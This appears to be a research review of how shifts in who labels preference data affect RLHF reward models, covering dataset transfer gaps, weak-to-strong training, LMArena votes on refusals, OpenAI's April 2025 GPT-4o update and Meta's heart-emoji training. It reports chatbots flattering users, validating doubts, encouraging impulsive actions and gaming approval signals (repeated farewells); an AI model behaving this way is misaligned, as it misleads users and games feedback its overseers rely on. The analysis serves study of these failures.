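| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The reward model that picked answers for the second round was trained on labels from the first. The first annotators' preferences therefore influenced which answers the later annotators could choose between, and a record of who labelled each pair would not show this.

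The online tranche was meant to fix a weakness in the reward models. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. One reason is that the early data contained few excellent answers. Good answers may also be harder to tell apart. Finally, two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores, which makes the choice between them less predictable. Accuracy can therefore fall from one round to the next even if every score is perfectly calibrated.

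The workforce also changed during the project. At first, about 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and hired others through the freelancing site Upwork. Bai and colleagues warn that the quality of the workforce probably improved as it changed, which makes it harder to judge how much the online data helped.

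Even the same workers may have judged differently over time. In one comparison, the gaps between chatbots were smaller than in an earlier study. The researchers point first to a change in how the models sampled their answers, but they also suggest that workers' expectations had shifted after weeks of talking to better chatbots, which would have changed the standard they used for labelling.

Meta's Llama 2 project had similar changes on a larger scale. Meta used 14 batches of preference data and trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. It added annotators along the way, and the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly tied rose.

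More near-ties can lower accuracy without any change in the reward model. Meta's helpfulness model was 80.7% accurate on the clearest pairs, 67.5% on "better", 60.9% on "slightly better" and 54.7% on the closest pairs. If an early batch had equal numbers in all four categories, the model's average accuracy on it would be 66.0%. If a late batch had 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the clearest pairs to the closest, the average would fall to 61.7%, even with the same accuracy within each category as before. To compare rounds fairly, a developer should therefore compare accuracy within each category, or reweight the categories to the same proportions.

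The extra near-ties probably came from better answers, since two good answers are often hard to choose between. But new annotators who were more likely to call a pair close would have produced the same trend. Meta also combined the test pairs from all its batches before reporting these accuracies, so the results do not show whether the reward model did worse on newer batches.

### Separating new answers from new annotators

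Zhang and colleagues varied the answers while keeping the prompts and the labeller the same. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers. For the first, they sampled Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct repeatedly. The second was PRISM's original answers from 21 models. For the third, they asked the Llama model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". A judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled every set, choosing whichever answer better expressed a given value.

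The researchers used each set to train chat models towards that value. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the judge found that an 8-billion-parameter model expressed the value better after DPO than before any of this training. A result of 50% means no change.

| Value the judge favoured | Llama, sampled repeatedly | 21 models | Llama, asked for diverse answers |
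|---|---|---|---|
| Secular and rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Economic and physical security | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The two Llama sets give the cleanest comparison because the same model wrote both. PRISM's original answers were also much shorter. When the answers did not differ on the value in question, the judge broke the tie at random, so the chat model learned nothing about that value from the label.

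This experiment changed how a model was sampled, not how good it was, and did not measure reward model accuracy. It still suggests a risk for later collection rounds, because RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, as Bai and colleagues note. They deployed several versions of their chatbot at once partly to counter this. Without a step like this, a new round could produce less informative labels from the same annotators.

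The next table sets out what changed in each comparison, and so which explanations remain open.

| Comparison | Annotators | Answers | Possible source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment, first and second waves | New and less educated | Same model | The new recruits, including the prompts they wrote |
| PRISM, pairs written by different models | Same pool | 21 models | Mainly the answers |
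| PRISM prompts with three sets of answers | Same judge | Changed | The answers |
| HH-RLHF, three tranches | Workforce changed | Improved | Either or both |
| Llama 2, 14 batches | Annotators added | Improved | Either or both |

A developer planning a new round can separate the effect of new annotators from the effect of new prompts and answers by having the new annotators label some old pairs and the returning annotators label some new ones. Suppose a reward model from the first round agrees with the old annotators on 70% of old pairs. If it agrees with the new annotators on 65% of the same pairs, the change of annotators accounts for a drop of five percentage points. If it agrees with the returning annotators on 60% of the new pairs, the new prompts and answers account for a drop of ten. The returning annotators should also relabel some of their own old pairs, in case their standards have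 shifted since the first round.

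## Training on one project's data and testing on another's

A developer who can't afford to collect new preference data may train a reward model on a public dataset that another project collected. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* measured the resulting loss of accuracy. The researchers trained reward models on one dataset at a time, then tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and from two others with the same broad aim. For helpfulness, they used Anthropic Helpful (the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF), HelpSteer3-Preference (in which several people graded each pair), and UltraFeedback (whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings).

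The table shows pairwise accuracy for three reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. Each was trained on its dataset's original labels, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.34% | 60.98% | 73.50% |
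| Anthropic Helpful | 67.76% | 72.64% | 71.47% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.26% | 64.67% | 77.31% |

On every test set, the model trained on the same dataset did best. The lowest accuracy was the HelpSteer3 model's 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, where always choosing the longer answer would score 59%.

### Separating a harder test from poor transfer

The HelpSteer3 model scored 79.34% at home and 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18.36 points. Not all of this comes from learning the wrong preferences, because even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.64% there. That model is the *target-trained reference*: a reward model of the same size, trained on the target source's own labels. It splits the drop in two:

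79.34 − 60.98 = (79.34 − 72.64) + (72.64 − 60.98) = 6.70 + 11.66.

The first part, 6.70 points, reflects a harder test set. The other 11.66 points are the transfer gap.

Anthropic's pairs may be harder because the two answers are often similar. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared the answers within each pair using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and found many more near-matches in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. The labels are also hard to predict, since even Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with its crowdworkers.

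In the reverse direction, the raw drop is misleadingly small because HelpSteer3 is the easier test set. The Anthropic Helpful model scored 72.64% on its own test set and 67.76% on HelpSteer3, a drop of only 4.88 points. But the reference for HelpSteer3 is 79.34%, so the transfer gap is 11.58 points, almost the same as in the first direction. For any two datasets, the two raw drops add up to the same total as the two transfer gaps (here 23.24 points), because the difference in difficulty raises one drop and lowers the other by the same amount.

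Ranking models by their raw drop in accuracy can put them in the wrong order. On UltraFeedback, the HelpSteer3 model scored 5.84 points below its home accuracy, while the Anthropic Helpful model scored only 1.17 points below its own. The HelpSteer3 model was still more accurate on UltraFeedback (73.50% against 71.47%), so it is the better choice for a developer working with that kind of data.

Nikulkov (2026) reports a more extreme case from a separate experiment in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, which trained standard Bradley-Terry reward models on all of HH-RLHF, on UltraFeedback and on Skywork's public collection of 80,000 preference pairs. The HH-RLHF model scored 72.2% on its own test set and 74.0% on Skywork's, so it appeared to improve on unfamiliar data. But the model trained on Skywork's pairs scored 92.6% on Skywork's test set, a transfer gap of 18.6 points. Here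 too, the model trained on the same dataset as the test set always did best, and the six gaps ranged from 9.4 to 18.6 points.

### What the average covers

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports an average transfer gap of 5.22 points across all 24 combinations of model family and dataset transfer it tests. It uses two families of language model, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, each with six transfers between helpfulness datasets and six between harmlessness datasets. The gap averages 8.4 points for the helpfulness transfers and 2.0 for the harmlessness transfers.

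The harmlessness average is low partly because some of the gaps are negative. A Llama model trained on RAIL, a dataset with labels based on several responsible-AI criteria, scored 96.48% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about which of two answers is safer. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.28%. All four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF beat the reference, and without them the overall average would be 7.4 points. It's better to treat the reference as a comparison than as a ceiling, which is what the researchers call it. Training on another dataset may teach the distinction just as well if the safer answer is usually easy to spot, and the reference may have picked up quirks in its own training labels.

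The training sets also differed in size, with 115,396 pairs in Anthropic Helpful, 53,748 in UltraFeedback and 17,708 in HelpSteer3. A lack of data can't explain why the Anthropic Helpful model did so badly on HelpSteer3, but it could explain part of the 11.66-point gap in the other direction. Shen and colleagues provide some evidence that this effect is small. They trained reward models on increasing amounts of data from four datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Adding pairs from the same dataset often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave a better result than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

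### Prompts, answers and labelling rules all changed

A transfer gap removes the effect of a harder test set, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because prompts, answers and labelling rules all changed together, as the researchers stress. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3, 275 in UltraFeedback and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as those in the other two. A model that learned to compare long, detailed answers may do badly on short ones even if both groups of annotators want the same thing.

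Simply favouring longer answers does not explain this, however. The preferred answer is the longer one in 56% of pairs in each of HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback and 59% in Anthropic Helpful, so favouring length would work about equally well on all three.

Random labelling errors are also unlikely to account for the larger gaps. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of UltraFeedback's labels at random, reward models kept 93% to 95% of their accuracy. HH-RLHF was less robust, and one of the four reward models kept only 79%. Random errors pull a preference towards 50% without reversing it, whereas a systematic difference between two groups of annotators can reverse it. An answer that wins 80% of comparisons would still win 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of them after the random flips, so it would still rank first.

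Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) changed fewer things at once in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. To test new prompts, they trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on comparisons between summaries of news articles. The same people had labelled both sets. To test new answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, had two Llama 3 models answer them, and had GPT-4 label the answers by UltraFeedback's procedure. Any loss of accuracy comes mainly from the change in texts, because the labelling stayed the same.

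The purpose of the study was to compare standard reward models with those implicit in DPO. A chat model trained with DPO can itself score an answer, by how much more likely the training made it:

r(answer) = β × log [Pr(answer after DPO) / Pr(answer before DPO)],

where β is a constant. Lin and colleagues found these implicit scores less accurate than a standard reward model's under both kinds of change. They also trained on one of three whole datasets and tested on five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the standard reward model won 52% of the comparisons, about what chance would give. On the other datasets it won more than 90%. A developer who tested only at home would have had no reason to prefer either method.

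Neither of the two controlled tests used an overlap set, so neither measured the effect of changing the labellers.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* is mainly about *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. It is a way to study how people could supervise future AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge. The researchers split each dataset's training pairs in half. A "teacher" with about a billion parameters learned from the original labels in one half. Then, for each pair in the other half, it estimated the probability that the first answer was better. An 8-billion-parameter "student" learned only from these estimates.

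Learning from a teacher instead of the original labels can also cause failure. The student's shortfall on another dataset is the transfer gap described earlier plus any loss from using the teacher. Averaged over the 24 combinations, the transfer gap is 5.22 points and the loss from using the teacher is 1.15, so most of the shortfall would remain even if the student learned from the original labels.

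The researchers suspected that training on one dataset pushes the student towards features that are useful only there, at the expense of more general knowledge from its original training. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises this drift. It keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before training and compares the two models' *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. For one answer, the penalty is

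D = average over the answer's tokens of ‖h − h₀‖² / d,

where h is the student's hidden state in the last layer, h₀ is the frozen copy's, and d is the length of the list. The student then minimises

preference loss + λ × (D for answer 1 + D for answer 2).

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training takes about 14% longer, and the developer can discard the frozen copy afterwards.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) had a similar aim in an earlier paper, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained a reward model to keep generating text from the same hidden states it used for scoring. With 400,000 training pairs, the most stable version of their method raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% on test data from the same source as the training data, and from 73.4% to 79.8% on an outside test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Freezing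 the hidden states completely gave accuracies of only 63.8% and 66.4% on the two tests, so a reward model needs to adapt them to some extent.

The next table shows what ANCHOR achieved for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.03% | 52.96% | 63.89% |
| Student | 75.74% | 54.42% | 68.69% |
| Student with ANCHOR | 77.60% | 61.15% | 71.82% |
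| Same size as student, original labels | 79.34% | 60.98% | 73.50% |

On Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR raised the student's accuracy by 6.73 points, bringing it level with the model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels. The student was still 11.49 points below the model trained on Anthropic Helpful, so ANCHOR had made up for the teacher's weak labels but barely reduced the transfer gap.

This was one of ANCHOR's better results. Over all 24 combinations, it reduced the average shortfall from 6.37 to 5.45 points. The gain carried over to a simple practical use, in which the researchers had the Llama models pick the best of four answers to UltraFeedback's prompts. ANCHOR raised the share of correct picks by an average of 2.2 points across the three training datasets.

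The penalty worked best at the lowest of the three strengths the researchers tried (λ = 0.0001), which gave the highest or joint-highest accuracy in all nine comparisons. Other ways of limiting change, such as stopping training early, also helped the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, though less on Anthropic Helpful. A penalty on changes to the network's weights did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback and worse on Anthropic Helpful. Preserving some of the original model generally seems to help, whatever the method.

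### Where ANCHOR failed

With Qwen models, transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful worked poorly, and ANCHOR made it worse. The small teacher scored 59.43% and the ordinary student 59.39%, but the student with ANCHOR scored only 56.82%. Stronger penalties lowered the score further, as did applying the penalty to the middle layers. Weak labels were not the main problem, since a Qwen model of the student's size scored only 58.40% after training on HelpSteer3's original labels, compared with 71.31% for the reference trained on Anthropic Helpful.

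In a rival method called SEAM, the original large model writes reasons for preferring one answer, based on stated principles, and the small model uses them to choose the label. The resulting Qwen student scored 64.15% on HelpSteer3, much worse than the others, but it agreed with Anthropic's crowdworkers most often, scoring 67.63% on Anthropic Helpful.

This pattern would make sense if the labels from the two sources favour conflicting qualities in some answers. A student that learned HelpSteer3's standard more faithfully would then make more mistakes by Anthropic's standard. Or the student may learn from HelpSteer3 to distinguish between long answers in ways that cause mistakes on short ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations. But if the labelling standards conflict, ANCHOR can't fix the problem, because neither the original model nor HelpSteer3 contains information about which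 standard the student should follow.

### Connectivity between training and test comparisons

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) propose a measure called *connectivity* for predicting poor transfer before training on a dataset. It tests whether two reward models could agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs.

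Let f and g be two possible scoring functions, and let Δf be the gap that f gives between the two answers in a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all choices of f and g, of

average of (Δf − Δg)² on training pairs / average of (Δf − Δg)² on test pairs.

Suppose f and g are identical except that g gives a bonus to refusals. They disagree only on pairs with one refusal and one real answer. If 1% of the training pairs and 25% of the test pairs are of this kind, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04, so connectivity is at most 0.04. The training data therefore contains little evidence about a choice that matters often in the test. If the training data had no such pairs, connectivity would be zero, and more data of the same kind could not show whether f or g was right.

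Pukdee and colleagues prove that accuracy depends on both connectivity and *margin*, the size of the true score gap between two answers. A reward model ranks a pair correctly as long as its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself. With high probability, and for any threshold k above zero,

accuracy ≥ Pr(margin ≥ k) − C / (k² × connectivity).

C decreases with more training data and increases with a more flexible class of models. Wide margins leave more room for error, while low connectivity allows large errors.

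To try this on real data, the researchers took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. One was SHP, which contains preferences between answers by Reddit users. For each dataset, they kept a Llama model frozen and trained only a linear scoring layer on top. They then tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, labeled by a strong existing reward model.

| Trained on | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
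|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The margins here come from the trained reward models because the true margins are unknown. Training on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF produced wider margins than training on SHP, but accuracy was about four points lower. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter, since both datasets emphasise safety while UltraFeedback consists mostly of general requests. A reward model can separate safe answers from unsafe ones by a wide margin but learn little about which of two harmless answers is more useful.

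Connectivity alone didn't predict the order either. SHP had the highest connectivity but came second, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly beat HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. Four datasets are too few to test a rule with two factors. The estimates are also hard to interpret. In theory, connectivity is 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's own training pairs scored only 0.0009, below SHP's. One likely reason is that the measure takes the worst case among thousands of dimensions, which makes it sensitive to small samples.

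A more basic limitation of connectivity for provenance shift is that its formula uses the prompts and answers but not the labels. The theorem behind it assumes that the training labels already follow the standard the developer wants. If two groups of annotators labelled the same pairs and disagreed on every one, the connectivity between their datasets would still be 1, the maximum.

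## Paid annotators and the users of public chatbots

Connectivity compares the texts in two datasets, but the people who labeled them may also have had different preferences. Movva and colleagues developed a way to find such differences without guessing them in advance. They applied it to seven public datasets, whose labels came from sources including paid annotators, visitors to the comparison site LMArena, and Reddit users.

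### Finding out what people chose

The method turns each answer into a text embedding and subtracts one embedding from the other. The resulting list of numbers represents how the two answers differ, but a person can't interpret it. The researchers therefore trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that describes each list using a few features and tries to reconstruct the list from them. They allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair. A positive value means the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value means the second does.

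GPT-5 named each feature by reading five pairs with high values and describing what set the two answers apart, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then used the description to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers kept a feature only if these judgments correlated significantly with its values, which left about 20 of the 32 in a typical dataset.

Finally, a logistic regression relates each feature to the labels:

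P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length).

The length term matters because people often prefer longer answers, and features such as headings are more common in those.

The first two steps use only the answers, so they show which preferences a dataset can measure. The regression also uses the labels to show which preferences the annotators expressed.

Movva and colleagues report each effect as the difference in win rate between answers that have more of a feature than their rival and answers that have less, at the same difference in length. An effect of −31 points therefore means that answers with more of the feature win roughly 34.5% of the time and those with less win roughly 65.5%, not that the win rate falls from 50% to 19%.

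The features predict preferences much better in some datasets than in others. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher prediction to a random pair in which the first answer won than to a random pair in which it lost. Guessing would score 0.5. On LMArena, the features reached 0.700 and a fine-tuned reward model reached 0.716. On HH-RLHF, the figures were 0.587 and 0.789, so the features miss most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset. The effects are also correlations, so people may have reacted to something else that tends to accompany a feature.

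### Opposite preferences about refusals and jokes

The table lists some of the effects that conflict between datasets. The last column shows the share of pairs in which the feature was active.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to the site | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Visitors to the site | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 points | 9% |
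| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Paid participants | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 points | 10% |
| Reddit | Users, through upvotes | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |

On LMArena, refusing had a larger effect on votes than any other feature. In the pairs where it was strongest, one model had usually refused a toxic request and the other had fulfilled it, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that fulfilled it. Voters still preferred sexual content after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals can't fully explain that preference.

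The feature names are only approximate. The refusal feature was active in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. The feature probably also covers partial or reluctant answers.

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features in the table don't match exactly. For a more direct comparison, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and had a language model look for them in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature. Reddit users favoured a critical stance, which Community Alignment annotators disliked. Across the datasets, people generally wanted direct, relevant answers and liked headings and lists.

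The HH-RLHF result partly reflects Anthropic's instructions, so it does not by itself show that the public wants fewer refusals than paid annotators do. Developers flip the red-teaming choices, so the penalty for engaging with violent requests reflects Anthropic's decision about what counts as better, not necessarily what the workers preferred to read. The two tasks also help explain why HH-RLHF penalises both deflecting and engaging. The Reddit data differ even more, because people wrote the answers and the researchers derived each label from upvotes.

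Other studies find that users dislike refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 LMArena votes, in which refusing on ethical grounds was associated with a fall in win rate from 36% to 8%. That analysis did not adjust for differences between the prompts that models refused and those they answered.

Kireyev handled this problem by using the randomness of language models. Given nearly identical prompts, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so he could compare what users did next. He had precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six he found no clear effect.

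The effect also depended on the users. For GPT-4o, it was among the largest in a sample of ordinary traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts. But sending another message is an imperfect sign of approval, since some users were retrying a request that the model had refused.

### The same instruction, different preferences

PRISM and Community Alignment shared an instruction but generated answers in different ways. This difference affects how to interpret a preference and which preferences the data can measure.

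In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and was advised to rent clothes or visit a thrift shop. Another wanted help building a website, and the answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the lower win rate, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The language model probably brought up the environment so often because it had been asked for diverse values.

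A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it. It would then misrepresent the annotators' views even though they had labelled every pair sensibly.

PRISM's participants disliked both answers that declined to give an opinion on controversial subjects (−14 points) and answers that stated a definite one (−8 points). They seem to have wanted a substantive answer that covered several viewpoints.

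Averages also hide differences within one annotator pool. Community Alignment's annotators preferred lists to prose, and answers in prose had a win rate 48 points lower. A regression that let the effect of prose vary between annotators estimated an average effect of −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42. If individual effects follow a normal distribution, almost a fifth of annotators prefer prose. The preference also varied with age, gender and education, so recruiting a different mix of people could change how strongly a reward model favours lists.

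### Relabelling LMArena's votes

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to change what a reward model learns from LMArena. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the feature was strongest. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

With the original votes, the model's accuracy on the safety questions was 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. After 1,000 swaps it was 46.2%, which is still less than half. The reported gain of 37% is therefore in percentage points, and accuracy rose about fivefold. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

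A thousand pairs is a small part of this data, which came from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 votes before filtering. Evidently, a few strongly one-sided pairs can greatly affect what a reward model learns about safety.

The swaps replace the voters' standard with the researchers'. Movva and colleagues call the original votes "misaligned", which is easy to accept for some of their examples, such as a vote for a story about a woman's sexual attraction to her dog. Other examples are less clear. One voter preferred a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who appears to have eaten the other passengers to an answer that declined to write it, and many people would consider the interview acceptable fiction.

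A developer can have good reasons to overrule such votes. A person who votes for instructions to commit a crime doesn't suffer the harm if someone else follows them. But swapping a label, unlike deleting it, trains the reward model on a preference for refusal that the voter didn't have. The higher RewardBench 2 score isn't proof that the new labels are right, since the benchmark applies its own standard for safe answers. The swapped labels are best understood as the developer's policy decision, and a record of the data should keep them separate from the original votes.

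Asking a different group of people might not have avoided the problem, because paid annotators without specific guidelines might well vote much as LMArena's visitors do. In the user study for *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to answers that complied in part. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%.

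The same votes also determine LMArena's public ranking of chatbots, which uses Elo ratings like those in chess. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with 1,000 swapped votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Against an equally rated model, a gain of that size would raise the expected win rate from 50% to about 66%.

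### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

LMArena's visitors know that they are comparing models. Most chatbot users leave only an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, and developers can train on those reactions too. OpenAI did so in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

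OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. (*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.) The second and fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, and that the weight on each signal affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

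OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how such a change can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank reply leads by

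(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w.

The frank reply is still ahead by 0.4 points at a weight of 20%, but the flattering reply is ahead by 0.2 points at 40%, even though neither signal has changed.

#### What the tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations of the model's behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

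The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, a signal also used to train the updated model. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on such a test even if it earns that approval through flattery.

The New York Times later reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but OpenAI overruled the team after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the report, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

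After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat problems with a model's personality as grounds to block a release even when A/B results were good, and give more weight to experts' impressions. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users. OpenAI had promised in its first account to revise how it used feedback and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not say in either account that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

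#### How far OpenAI's account supports a causal claim

OpenAI's account gives good reason to think that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, since the behaviour became much more noticeable when the update arrived. It does not establish that the thumbs signal was responsible, because OpenAI released and withdrew several changes together. Isolating the signal would require comparing two models that differed only in whether their training included it, and neither account reports such a comparison. The earlier tests of each change on its own don't help, because they may not have measured sycophancy.

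Some of the trouble began before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who had had extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

The case is also an incomplete example of a change in who supplied the preference data, because OpenAI did not say who or what produced its main reward signal. We therefore can't say that users' preferences simply replaced those of paid annotators.

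### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) say in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that OpenAI's account is consistent with biased feedback causing sycophancy but leaves the mechanism unresolved. They work out mathematically when training against a reward model makes a chatbot agree more often with users' false beliefs.

Let p be the share of replies that agree with a false belief before training. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The constant β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. The share of agreeing replies then changes by

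p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among agreeing replies, m₀ is the average among the others, and Z is the average over all replies. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply half a point higher than every correction. With β = 1, agreement rises to 41%. With β = 4, it rises to 76%. A modest bias in the reward model can therefore change the chatbot's behaviour substantially. If the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

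Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in reward between replies that agree with the user and replies that correct them, across a range of models and datasets. Such gaps were common and predicted which way behaviour changed. This supports the mechanism in general, but it can't show that ChatGPT's users supplied such a bias in April 2025.

### Training on users' reactions at Meta

Meta has published a more controlled test of training on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the company's chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of replies did. They then trained three versions of a chat model to score well on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on the heart prediction. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of the three.

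| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received, against the first version | Helpfulness score, against the first version | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The extra weight made the chatbot's replies more cheerful and cut its follow-up questions by about half, since nothing else in the training differed. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often left one as they ended a conversation. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user had given no sign of leaving.

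The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on comparisons by expert annotators. Han and colleagues found that this score and the reward for hearts usually rose together, so the score's fall is weak evidence that annotators and users wanted different things. Their explanation for the fall is that a model trained harder for hearts has less capacity to improve in other ways.

As on LMArena, users tended not to reward refusals. The heart model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, and filtering its training data with a safety classifier barely helped. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

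The experiment shows that training on users' reactions can change a chatbot's manner in ways that users reward but developers don't want. The researchers measured tone and farewells, so the results do not show that training on hearts or thumbs makes a chatbot endorse false beliefs.

Nie and colleagues studied thumbs-up reactions in Meta's social chatbots, which are closer to the signal that OpenAI used. They trained a model to predict the reactions and found that it generally agreed with their preference reward model about which chatbot was better. Even so, they judged it unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

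- Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question and a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over useful questions.
- Users tended to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. The researchers compare this bias with ChatGPT's sycophancy, though wishing someone a good night is much milder than encouraging an impulsive decision.
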